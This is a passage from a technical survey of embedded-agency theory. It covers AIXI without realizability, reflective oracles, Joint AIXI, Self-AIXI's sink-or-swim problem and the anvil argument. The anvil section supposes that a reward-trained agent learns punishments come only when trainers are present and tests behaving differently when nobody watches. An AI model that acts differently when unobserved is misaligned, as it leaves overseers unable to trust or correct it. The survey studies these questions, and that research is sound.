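The bound also limits only the total loss, so a predictor can satisfy it while missing an obvious pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, recounts an example by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who construct a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. They choose the odd-numbered bits based on the universal mixture's own forecasts, so that the mixture infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1.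 A simple computable predictor gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and then copies it to predict the even bit. The mixture's total loss exceeds this predictor's by at most a bounded amount, so the mixture must make up on the odd bits what it loses on the even ones. The mixture does learn the rule if its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1.

For an agent that acts, the gap is wider. Suppose a player in matching pennies uses the mixture to forecast the opponent's next side from the sides shown so far, then shows the side it considers more likely. The opponent can work out this choice and always show the other side, so the mixture never gives the side that comes up a probability above 1/2. Suppose this probability falls short of 1/2 by 0.1/t² in round t, giving 0.4, 0.475, 0.489 and so on. Over all rounds, the player's prediction loss then exceeds that of a fair-coin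 forecaster by only about 0.35. But the player loses every round of the game, while someone who chose by tossing a coin would win half of them on average.

AIXI's hypotheses also take its actions as input, so they include the short program "the opponent shows the opposite of whatever the agent shows". This program fits every round against an opponent that runs AIXI and inverts its choice. AIXI therefore learns to predict its losses almost perfectly, but it keeps losing. The opponent's choice actually depends only on the history, so a policy that always did the opposite of what AIXI would do would win every round. The bound on prediction loss still holds, but AIXI's reward is as far below the best available reward as it can be.

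The published optimality results for AIXI and Thompson sampling don't fill this gap because they assume realizability, as MIRI's essay points out. According to the essay, without realizability beliefs may oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be badly wrong.

### An oracle for questions about itself

Restoring realizability requires a hypothesis class that contains its own best predictors and agents. Simulation won't provide one, because if two agents each simulate the other to see what it will do, neither simulation ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't provide one either, because an agent that mixes over all programs with a halting oracle is again harder to compute than those programs. Kusum notes that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle.

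A reflective oracle avoids this by randomising some of its answers. A query to it consists of a program T that may use coin flips, an input x and a threshold p. It asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may itself send queries to the oracle, including queries about T. The oracle has to obey these rules:

```
P(T outputs 1 on x) > p        →  answer 1 ("yes")
P(T outputs 0 on x) > 1 − p    →  answer 0 ("no")
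neither                        →  either answer, or a random one
```

If T always stops, the oracle's answer is unconstrained only when the threshold p equals the probability that T outputs 1. If T sometimes runs forever, the answer is unconstrained over a range of thresholds. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and never stops with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer "yes" when p is below 0.5 and "no" when p is above 0.8, and any answer is allowed in between.

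Randomising the oracle's answers resolves the obvious paradox. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle says "yes" with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must always say "yes", which contradicts r being below 1/2. If r is above 1/2, the oracle must always say "no", which is also a contradiction. So r must be 1/2. T then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and neither rule applies, so the oracle can consistently answer by tossing a fair coin. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to say "yes" with probability 0.7.

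Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that some oracle satisfies the rules for all queries at once. Their proof doesn't show how to find one, but Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that approximates one, which makes the oracle limit-computable. At stage k, the procedure assigns provisional answers to the first k queries, each a probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It then runs every program in those queries for k steps and checks whether the output probabilities seen so far violate a rule. If they don't, it moves on to stage k + 1, where it may change each earlier answer only slightly. If it finds no acceptable answers there, it goes back and tries others.

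Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so the search can return to it only finitely often. Because a reflective oracle exists, some path never reaches a dead end. Each answer therefore eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell at a given moment whether it has.

Reflective oracles answer questions about arbitrary programs, but they can't replace a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use them to decide in general which programs stop, because a reflective oracle can assign a program's probability of never stopping to either output. Reflective oracles are still not computable.

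### Agents and worlds at one level

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary programs in the mixture with programs that can query a reflective oracle. The goal was a theory of learning for worlds that contain other, equally powerful reasoners, which ordinary AIXI cannot model accurately. With the oracle, the agent and the worlds it considers can be at the same level of computability.

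In their proof, Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and take the class of all environments that programs can compute with it. If a program sometimes fails to produce a percept, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every environment's probabilities add up to 1.

They then show that the class contains its own mixture. A program with access to the oracle can approximate the weighted sum of all environments from below, and the oracle completes the result as it does the others. This step fails for ordinary programs because the universal mixture is only lower semicomputable and its forecasts are only limit-computable.

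The last step is to choose the action. Suppose the agent has two actions, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. Let T be a program that outputs 1 with probability

```
(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2
```

and let the agent ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says "yes" and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then it makes no difference which action the agent takes. The agent never has to find out whether there is a tie, which was one of the things that made AIXI so hard to compute.

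The same step removes the contradiction in matching pennies. Take a single round with reward 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and let a and b be the probabilities that the matcher and the other player show heads. The matcher's expected reward is b for heads and 1 − b for tails, so its program T outputs 1 with probability b. The other player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, so the other player would always show tails and b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, the matcher would always show tails and b would be 1. The only consistent solution is a = b = 1/2, where the oracle chooses each player's side at random. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

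A Bayesian agent with a prior over this class therefore gives its true environment positive prior probability (a "grain of truth"), even when that environment contains other Bayesian agents over the same class. The value it expects from its own policy approaches the true value with probability 1. Leike and colleagues assume that rewards are between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount function is computable. They do not assume that the environment forgets its past or allows recovery from mistakes.

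A grain of truth doesn't make the agent play well, however. Leike and colleagues distinguish several cases, and how well the agents play depends heavily on what they already know.

| What the agents know | Kind of agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's policies | Optimal | The policies exist and form a Nash equilibrium, even after moves that nobody makes. For a computable game they are limit-computable. |
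| The game, which repeats for ever, and that all players are Bayesian | Bayes-optimal | With probability 1, each player eventually stays within any chosen ε of its best response. |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Bayes-optimal | Play may never approach an equilibrium. |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. |

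The failure example uses dogmatic priors of the kind described earlier. In matching pennies, one agent has a dogmatic prior for playing the repeating sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other has one for always playing heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the other player wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to what the other does, but its prior keeps it from trying. This happens even though each agent's hypothesis class contains the other's true policy and each agent predicts its own rewards correctly. Reflective oracles make the true world a possible hypothesis, but the problems of too little exploration and bad priors remain.

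Thompson sampling overcomes the bad priors here, as it did in the single-agent case. But the agents still learn only on-policy, so their equilibrium may not hold after moves that none of them makes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the subject in 2025 with *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. An extensive-form game unfolds move by move. Kusum takes from the paper a slightly stricter kind of reflective oracle, in which each program and input has a single threshold where the answer changes from "yes" to "no". With this oracle, the paper constructs a predictor that belongs to the reflective class and gives every sequence at least as much probability as the weighted sum of the whole class does. The any-sequence bound therefore holds against every predictor that a program can compute with the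 oracle, not just against ordinary computable ones.

Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy, and its theory assumes that an optimal policy is among the policies it considers. Wyeth and Hutter report that the 2025 proof also shows that reflective oracles can supply a class of policies for which this assumption is true.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the idea to whole universes with a construction called the reflective universal inductor. Each universe is a single program that generates both the agent's percepts and its actions. The class includes all computable universes and gives more weight to simpler ones, and the paper reports a proof that its embedded agents have a grain of truth in this class. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents in that universe are also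 learning. The agents can then predict each other consistently without endlessly nested simulations. Including the agent's actions in the class does not settle what the agent gains from forecasting them.

Kusum uses the 2025 predictor to revisit the sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. A hybrid hypothesis predicts each even bit by copying the preceding odd bit, and uses the reflective predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. A program with access to the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hybrid is in the class. The hybrid and the predictor have the same loss on the odd bits, and the hybrid has no loss on the even bits. The bound on their total difference in loss therefore limits the predictor's loss on the even bits alone, and the predictor can no longer offset mistakes there with gains elsewhere.

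If the description of the rule, including the fixed overhead, takes 100 bits, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most 69.3, however the odd bits arise. It therefore gives the correct value a probability below 1/2 on fewer than 100 even bits. Kusum proves a similar result for rules that specify only a range for the next bit's probability. If the limits of the range are computable, the predictor's forecasts approach that range with probability 1 in every world that obeys the rule. This helps embedded agents because they can learn one regularity in a world that they cannot model as a whole.

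She also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. For example, if forecasts between 0.69 and 0.71 are given less weight near the ends of that range, and their total weight grows without limit, then the weighted share of 1s that follow them ends up in the range too. MIRI listed calibration among the things that can fail without realizability, but this form requires no assumption about the source.

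A calibrated player can still lose every round of matching pennies. Its forecasts are calibrated if they approach 1/2 and half of the outcomes are heads, but an opponent from outside the class can ensure that each forecast is slightly on the wrong side of 1/2. Kusum's theorems are about prediction and don't extend to reward.

She then constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts let a program recover every hypothesis in the class. The predictor stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after special histories, which changes at most one forecast along any sequence. For this predictor, the reflective class consists exactly of the hypotheses that programs can compute from its forecasts, so someone with access to the forecasts can describe the class without separate access to the oracle.

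### What the oracle assumes

There are many reflective oracles, and the rules don't determine which one is used. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Each driver is making the best response to the other if the oracle has both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random, even though they crash half the time when they choose at random. All three sets of answers satisfy the rules. Two reflective agents agree on one of them because they consult the same oracle, but the theory doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to share it.

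The agents also have unlimited computing power. In its essay, MIRI objects that they know every consequence of their own beliefs, whereas a real agent might know the correct laws of physics but be unable to work out what they imply. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, mainly because a limit-computable oracle gives reflective AIXI an anytime algorithm, one that can be stopped at any point for a provisional answer. No such algorithm is known for exact AIXI. But Wyeth and Hutter consider the unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it leaves open how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

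An anytime algorithm is of limited help. As with the universal mixture, an agent that stops the approximation by a computable rule is an ordinary computable agent, so the theorems about the limit don't cover it and Putnam's argument applies to it. Two agents that stop at different stages may also use different answers to the same query, losing the agreement that the shared oracle provided.

The most important assumption is that the agent and the world have equal computing power. The reflective class includes every computable world, but none of those worlds can contain a reflective agent that uses an exact oracle, because no computable process can answer all of the oracle's queries. A world that contains such agents must have the oracle too. If physics is computable, as Leike considers plausible, then any agent that physics can run is also computable. Its world has to run everything else as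 well, so the agent has less computing power than the world. Reflective oracles make the two equal only by giving both access to an oracle, which a computable world doesn't have.

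## Does it help if the agent predicts its own actions?

A hypothesis can also include the agent without an oracle if its program prints the agent's actions as well as its percepts. AIXI's hypotheses read the actions as input, so none of them can explain why the agent acts as it does. A program that printed both would generate the whole history, as a world containing the agent would. The agent would then predict its own actions in the same way as it predicts everything else.

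Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, writes that he was once convinced he had solved the problem this way. Most researchers assumed the idea would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody had proved that it would.

### Actions as evidence

To settle the question, Wyeth and Hutter define an agent called Joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's original mixture over programs without input to the sequence a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ … of actions and percepts. The probability it assigns to a percept is the mixture's probability given the history and the latest action. Otherwise it plans as AIXI does, maximising over its future actions and averaging over the percepts.

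AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only when a percept arrives. Joint AIXI also changes them when it acts, because each hypothesis ν now gives its actions a probability too:

```
new weight of ν  =  old weight of ν × ν(a_t | history) / ξ(a_t | history)
```

The agent works out this update separately for each action it considers, so its beliefs about the world depend on the action. For example, suppose there are two programs with weight 1/2 each. In one it rains, and the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.9. In the other it stays dry, and the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.1. A dry walk gives a reward of 1, or 0.9 if the agent carries an umbrella. A walk in the rain gives 0.5 with an umbrella and 0 without.

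| Action | Chance of rain (AIXI) | Expected reward (AIXI) | Chance of rain (Joint AIXI) | Expected reward (Joint AIXI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Leave it | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

AIXI takes the umbrella, but Joint AIXI leaves it at home because doing so would be evidence of a dry day, even though umbrellas don't affect the weather.

Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. The agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action would cause.

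Experience partly corrects the mistake. If the agent leaves the umbrella at home every day, rain or shine, it gives more weight to programs that predict this, and leaving the umbrella no longer looks like a sign of dry weather. But taking the umbrella may still look like a sign of rain, and because the agent never takes it, the agent may never learn otherwise.

### A world that copies the agent

Joint AIXI's actions come from maximising reward, not from any program in its mixture, so the full history of actions and percepts can fall outside its hypothesis class even if the environment is very simple. Wyeth and Hutter couldn't find useful guarantees for the actions, so they treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them and ask whether the agent still learns to predict the percepts.

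It can fail even in a very simple environment, where the action is a bit and the percept is a reward equal to that bit. For some action sequences, the history is the sequence of repeated bits from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, on which the universal mixture's predictions never converge. The joint mixture's probability for the whole percept sequence then goes to zero. For instance, if it assigned the correct percept a probability of 0.9 on 100 occasions, the product of those probabilities would be below 0.00003.

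AIXI's own mixture cannot fail like this. It includes the program "copy the action", so the probability it gives the percepts never falls below that program's weight, whatever the agent does. One mixture dominates another if it gives every history at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture, which matters because the loss bounds for universal prediction all come from domination.

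Rescaling the mixture's probabilities removes the failure, as it did with the original sequence. Wyeth and Hutter show that in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, the rescaled mixture's probability for the correct percept approaches 1 for any sequence of actions, as long as percepts keep coming. The proof uses the fact that a program can compute the next percept in such an environment.

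Together, the two results show that the original mixture keeps assigning the missing probability to the possibility that no further percept will come. It can't be assigning that probability to the wrong percept, because the wrong percept's share vanishes after rescaling.

It is unknown how Joint AIXI would behave. An adversary chooses the harmful actions, and nobody has shown that the agent would produce them. In the copying world, the best policy is to choose 1 forever, which gives the history 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The joint mixture predicts this history easily.

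The positive result is also limited, since it covers only deterministic environments and doesn't establish how fast the agent learns. It is an open problem whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. They also conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate the joint mixture, because using actions as evidence should sometimes improve the forecasts.

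They describe a compromise between the two mixtures. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its forecasts of percepts given actions, then mixes these environments with weights that only percepts can change. One of the joint hypotheses is the joint mixture itself, and another is AIXI's mixture combined with an agent that acts at random, so the compromise dominates both mixtures. It therefore contains both an evidential forecaster and a causal one, and each gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the percepts.

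Reflective oracles remove the original difficulty by bringing the agent's own actions back into the hypothesis class. The agent can then learn from its own behaviour with the usual convergence guarantees, which helps a lot in some worlds.

### Playing against a copy

An agent's choices are good evidence about the world if the world contains something that decides in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this idea for what it calls embedded Bayesian agents, which have hypotheses about whole universes and update on their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent behaves exactly like a dualistic agent if its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent, so any difference between them comes from hypotheses in which the policy and environment are correlated.

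A prior that favours simple universes creates correlations between the agent's policy and its environment. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Two unrelated agents then take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of the same agent take little more than 1,000. The prior therefore favours a universe with two copies by a factor of nearly 2^1000. The correlations also help with prediction because, averaged over the agent's prior, a mixture that keeps them never has a higher loss than one that treats policy and environment as independent.

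The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. But the copies always do the same thing, so each gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

The agents don't need to know in advance that they are copies. Suppose they play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let c be the current probability that the other is a copy, and let p be the probability that an independent player would cooperate in this round. Then:

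```
value of cooperating  =  2·[c + (1 − c)·p]
value of defecting    =  c·1 + (1 − c)·(1 + 2p)
difference            =  2c − 1
```

The agent cooperates if c is above 1/2, whatever p is. Every round in which both players do the same thing raises c, because a copy was certain to match and an independent player was not. If m_k is the prior probability that an independent player would have defected in all of the first k rounds, then after k mutual defections c equals α/(α + (1 − α)·m_k). Here is what happens with α = 0.2 and some invented values of m_k:

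| Mutual defections so far | m_k | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From then on, both players cooperate forever. But this depends on the prior. If m_k levels off at 0.1, because a tenth of the prior is on policies that always defect against a defector, then cooperation starts only if α is above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. With α = 0.05, the probability of a copy never gets above 0.35 and both players defect forever.

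It is less clear that this requires an embedded agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that a dualistic agent can reach the same cooperation with the same threshold if it gives weight α to an environment that copies its action. Such an agent cooperates because it falsely believes its choice causes the other player's. The paper argues that a large α is harder to justify for this hypothesis than for a universe with two identical agents. But "the other player does what I do" is a very short program, and AIXI's mixture already includes it, so the difference in weight may not favour the embedded agent in practice.

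The usual notion of stable play doesn't cover this kind of cooperation. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because that test assumes that the other player's policy stays the same. The paper proposes two alternatives:

- In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each policy is the best response to that agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. The beliefs must be correct about everything that actually happens.
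- In an **embedded equilibrium**, all agents share one account of what a change in one agent's policy would imply about the rest of the universe.

If the agents have a grain of truth and give every history a nonzero probability, their play in repeated games comes arbitrarily close to the first kind of equilibrium. If they also use the same mixture, it comes arbitrarily close to the second kind.

Ruling out probabilities of zero avoids the 0/0 in the choice between five and ten dollars, but it does not determine what the agent expects from an action it almost never takes, because that depends on its unlikely hypotheses. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to "we both cooperate" and ε to "we both defect". However small ε is, the agent is certain that if it defects, the other will too, so it cooperates. If it instead gave ε to "I defect and the other cooperates", it would expect a payoff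 of 3 from defecting, so it would defect. An embedded equilibrium takes these expectations from a distribution that someone has to supply from outside, so it does not determine whether copies should cooperate until that distribution is fixed.

In environments where the agent also has to learn how rewards work, the subjective concept rules out almost nothing. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent only needs a dogmatic prior for its own policy. The paper proves the same for the corresponding concept for dualistic agents. It concludes that embedded agents need stronger exploration, and leaves open how to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to them.

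### Predicting the rest of the plan

Joint AIXI and the agents in the prisoner's dilemma still choose their future actions by maximising over them. They predict their own actions only to learn about the world. An agent can also use such predictions in place of planning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed one such agent, called Self-AIXI.

Self-AIXI has a mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a separate mixture over policies, which it updates on its own actions. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it maximises only over its current action and predicts its later ones.

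This can still lead to long-term planning. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a corridor and the agent at first expects to wander at random. One step from the end, it picks the right move because the reward is immediate. Once the policy mixture learns to predict this move, being one step from the end looks valuable. That makes the right move two steps from the end look better too. As the predictions improve, the agent effectively plans further ahead.

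Catt and colleagues mainly wanted to save computation, since AIXI repeats its whole search after every percept. Systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program by DeepMind, already train a policy to predict the results of their own search, but little theory explains when this is optimal. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

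The main theorem shows that, for the ideal agent, the value of Self-AIXI's policy under its own environment mixture approaches the best possible value, on average over the histories it produces in the true environment. In the limit, Self-AIXI is therefore as good as AIXI when judged by AIXI's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The two agents' true rewards become equal only if Self-AIXI's mixture also learns to predict what would happen if it followed AIXI's policy.

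Besides a grain of truth about the agent's own policy, which reflective oracles can supply, the theorem requires a condition that Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy. Define the gap after a history as the difference between the best possible value and the value of continuing as the policy mixture predicts. The condition limits how much larger this gap can be after an unusual action than after the agent's normal ones. If the ratio is at most 1 + α and the discount factor is γ, the proof gives

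```
gap now  ≤  β + γ·(1 + α)·(gap one step later)
```

where β is the improvement that a single step of maximising still finds. β goes to zero as the agent learns to predict itself. If γ(1 + α) is below 1, the gap has to go to zero too. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, for example, it can't stay above β/0.055, or about 18 times β. But if γ(1 + α) is 1 or more, the inequality allows a gap of any size. At γ = 0.9, this means that the gap after an unusual action may be at most about 11% larger than the gap after a normal one. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1%.

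Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except for exotic classes. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a proof that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the case that matters most for a universal agent.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives an example of how the condition can fail. An agent on one island wants to get to another. It is an excellent swimmer, so it could swim across. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink and drown, which would be much worse than staying where it is.

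Suppose each step on the first island gives a reward of 0.5, including the step in which the agent jumps. After jumping, it gets a reward of 1 per step if it swims and 0 if it sinks. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and jumping and then swimming is worth 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. AIXI assumes it will make the best choice in the water, so it jumps.

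Self-AIXI uses its policy mixture to predict its own actions. If it predicts that it will swim with probability s, jumping is worth 0.05 + 0.9·s, which is more than 0.5 only if s is above 1/2. If s is 0.4, the agent stays, so it never observes itself in the water and gets no direct evidence that it would swim. It would swim, though, because once it is in the water, a single step of maximising is enough to choose swimming.

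These values do not satisfy the theorem's condition. Once the agent expects to stay on the island, its gap there is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. In the water the gap would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is 33% larger, but the theorem allows at most 11%.

This is the same trap as in the earlier example of an untried action, except that the agent is unsure about itself rather than its environment. A preference for simple policies doesn't clearly help. "I always do what looks best" is a simple hypothesis, but an agent that distrusts itself in the water stays on land because that looks best. Its behaviour on land gives it no evidence about whether it would swim or sink, because that behaviour is the same in either case.

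### A theorem about self-trust

"Sink or swim" suggests that an agent needs only enough trust in its later choices. Wyeth tried to prove this in July 2025 for an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. This agent combines this section's two ideas, since it has a single mixture over actions and percepts, built with reflective oracles, and maximises over only one step.

With reflective oracles, it makes little difference whether an agent has one joint mixture or separate mixtures for policies and environments. A program with access to the oracle can combine the two separate mixtures into a joint hypothesis, which the joint mixture therefore includes. The joint mixture's forecasts of actions also form a policy in the policy class, and its forecasts of percepts form an environment in the environment class. Each approach therefore dominates the other. Wyeth concludes that an agent with separate mixtures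 can approximately learn that it is embedded, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it isn't. The copying world shows that this equivalence doesn't hold for ordinary programs.

The self-trust theorem was the claim that, in a deterministic environment ψ, for any ε there is a δ such that an agent with actual policy π is within ε of optimal if it gives weight at least 1 − δ to "the environment is ψ and I follow π". An agent that makes the best choice at each step, and expects to go on doing so, would then be close to the best overall. This would have replaced Catt and colleagues' condition with one that is much easier to understand.

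Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof replaces the value of the agent's future with the value of the best next action, and repeats this at each later step. This works for actions the agent takes, where its beliefs about itself are nearly correct. But the best action may be one the agent doesn't take, and the agent may greatly underestimate its value.

In the islands example, this can happen even when the agent trusts itself almost completely. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to its true policy, "I stay here, but I would swim if I were in the water", and nearly all the rest to "I jump and then sink". When it considers jumping, it treats the jump as evidence about its policy. The true policy gave jumping a probability of zero, so that policy's weight drops to zero, and the agent becomes almost certain that it would sink. It therefore stays, which is consistent with its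 true policy. The same happens with a weight of 0.999999, so no δ above zero is small enough to rule it out.

The agent never leaves its island because it updates its weights on its own action when it considers the jump. If it kept its old weights, it would expect to swim with probability 0.99, and it would jump. But the same kind of update let the copies in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, so removing it would make the outcome worse there. Wyeth notes that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent about whether to update on the agent's own action.

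Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair the theorem, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. A more reliable remedy is to plan further ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that maximise over several steps and use self-prediction only beyond them. On the islands, two steps are enough, because the agent then chooses between swimming and sinking as part of its plan. If the number of steps grows without limit and the errors in the agent's optimisation shrink to zero, its policy becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs, even without the sensible off-policy condition. But the agent then does more and more of the planning that Self-AIXI was supposed to avoid.

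Planning further ahead also requires the agent to assume that it will control its later actions. Wyeth thinks some trade-off is unavoidable. Self-AIXI can represent the possibility that it won't do what it now intends, while an agent that maximises over its whole future can't. On the islands this doubt is unfounded, and the agent loses nearly half of the reward it could have had because of it. The same doubt might keep it from drowning if something in the water really could interfere with its decisions.

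## Can the agent learn that the world can damage or alter it?

A real machine interacts with its surroundings through more than AIXI's two channels, actions and percepts. Its processor gives off heat, radiation can flip bits in its memory, and a heavy object can smash it. People have argued for over a decade about whether AIXI could learn about such effects, usually using an anvil as the example.

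### The anvil argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a physical AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger (2014) makes the case in a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. He argues that AIXI can't represent its own destruction because its hypotheses only output percepts. Xia points out that AIXI could learn a lot about its own hardware, for instance from a scanner that reads its transistors. Bensinger replies that this would only help AIXI predict the scanner's readings, and that AIXI still couldn't conclude that smashing the transistors would end its experience or change its choices. It might even expect that destroying a camera with a dirty lens would improve its view.

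Xia suggests adding programs that halt. Bensinger answers that these programs would get too little weight. A program that predicts the whole history so far and then halts needs extra instructions, and nothing AIXI has experienced favours them. If these instructions take 20 bits, the halting program has about a millionth of the weight of one that continues. Xia objects that a good predictor who sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then zeros for ever. But an agent's experience rarely follows such a regular countdown before an accident, and every run of zeros that AIXI has seen has ended.

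AIXI can represent its own destruction to some extent. The universal mixture includes programs that stop printing and programs that print a black image and a reward of 0 for ever. One of the three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on drafts of Bensinger's posts saw no real distinction between these outcomes and death. If rewards are never negative, nothing could be worse for AIXI than either of these outcomes.

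The claim about weights is harder to judge. Suppose the shortest program that fits AIXI's percepts simulates a world with a camera and a cable. In that program, crushing the cable stops the signal without any extra instruction, whereas a program in which AIXI goes on seeing needs an exception. One commenter on Bensinger's post made this argument. Another replied that every hypothesis must single out AIXI's hardware anyway, because it has to specify where the percepts come from and where the actions go. Neither counted the bits these programs would need, and the count would depend on the reference machine.

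### Learning from near misses

If AIXI doesn't fear anvils from the start, someone could try to teach it to. Hutter suggested that a person watch the agent and control its reward, lowering it a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar dangers. He adds that it may notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the reward button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

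Small punishments may not be enough either. Suppose the untried action in the earlier trap example is jumping off a cliff, and AIXI gives the trap a probability of 0.4. Jumping is then worth 6 and staying is worth 5, so a punishment of 0.1 near the edge won't stop it. To be safe, the trainers would have to make AIXI expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still collect.

AIXI learns better from harmless damage because it gives AIXI true information. Xia proposes holding a magnet to one of the robot's fuses so that AIXI sees the robot's arm slow down. A commenter describes an AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities. When one breaks, the agent stops receiving data from that city and can no longer act there. It can then predict what would happen if all the machines broke, without having experienced it.

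The anonymous researcher added that any learner, including a human, may do something fatal before learning that it is fatal. AIXI is safer in this respect than agents with added exploration, which would be more likely to drop the anvil on themselves.

The anvil argument therefore survives only in a narrower form. AIXI can represent a future in which an accident makes it lose all its reward, but to expect such a future it needs a suitable prior or experience of milder accidents. People who see others suffer brain damage readily conclude that their own thinking could be damaged, because they regard themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI can't draw this inference, because its actions are inputs to its hypotheses, so no hypothesis can describe the machinery that chooses them. Bensinger wants to replace this fixed arrangement with revisable "bridge hypotheses" about how an agent's experiences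 correspond to physical states, though he admits that the proposal is still informal.

### When computing changes the world

Effects other than damage can also bypass the two channels. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game called Heating Up. The agent can take one prize from a box, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take ten, for a reward of 10. To crack it, the agent has to reverse a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys all the prizes and the reward is 0.

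Soares argues that no environment in Hutter's framework can express this game. Suppose two agents both send the correct code to the box, but one found it by a long search and the other had it stored from the beginning. They send the same action after the same history, so an ordinary environment has to treat them alike, but in the game the first gets 0 and the second gets 10.

Wyeth doesn't think this is a good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, then "start the search" is one of its actions and the temperature is one of its percepts. The agent can learn that the search destroys the prizes, just as it learns anything else about its environment. If the agent doesn't control its computations, the game is somewhat unfair, but with enough experience of similar situations it can still predict that its hardware will heat up.

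This solves the learning problem in the game, but the agent may not control all of its computation. In a two-player version, an opponent cooperates only with a robot that stays cool. The robot gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if the opponent defects. AIXItl always searches through a vast number of programs before it acts, so the robot heats up and gets 1. Even if AIXItl predicts this perfectly, none of its available actions reduces the amount of computation it does.

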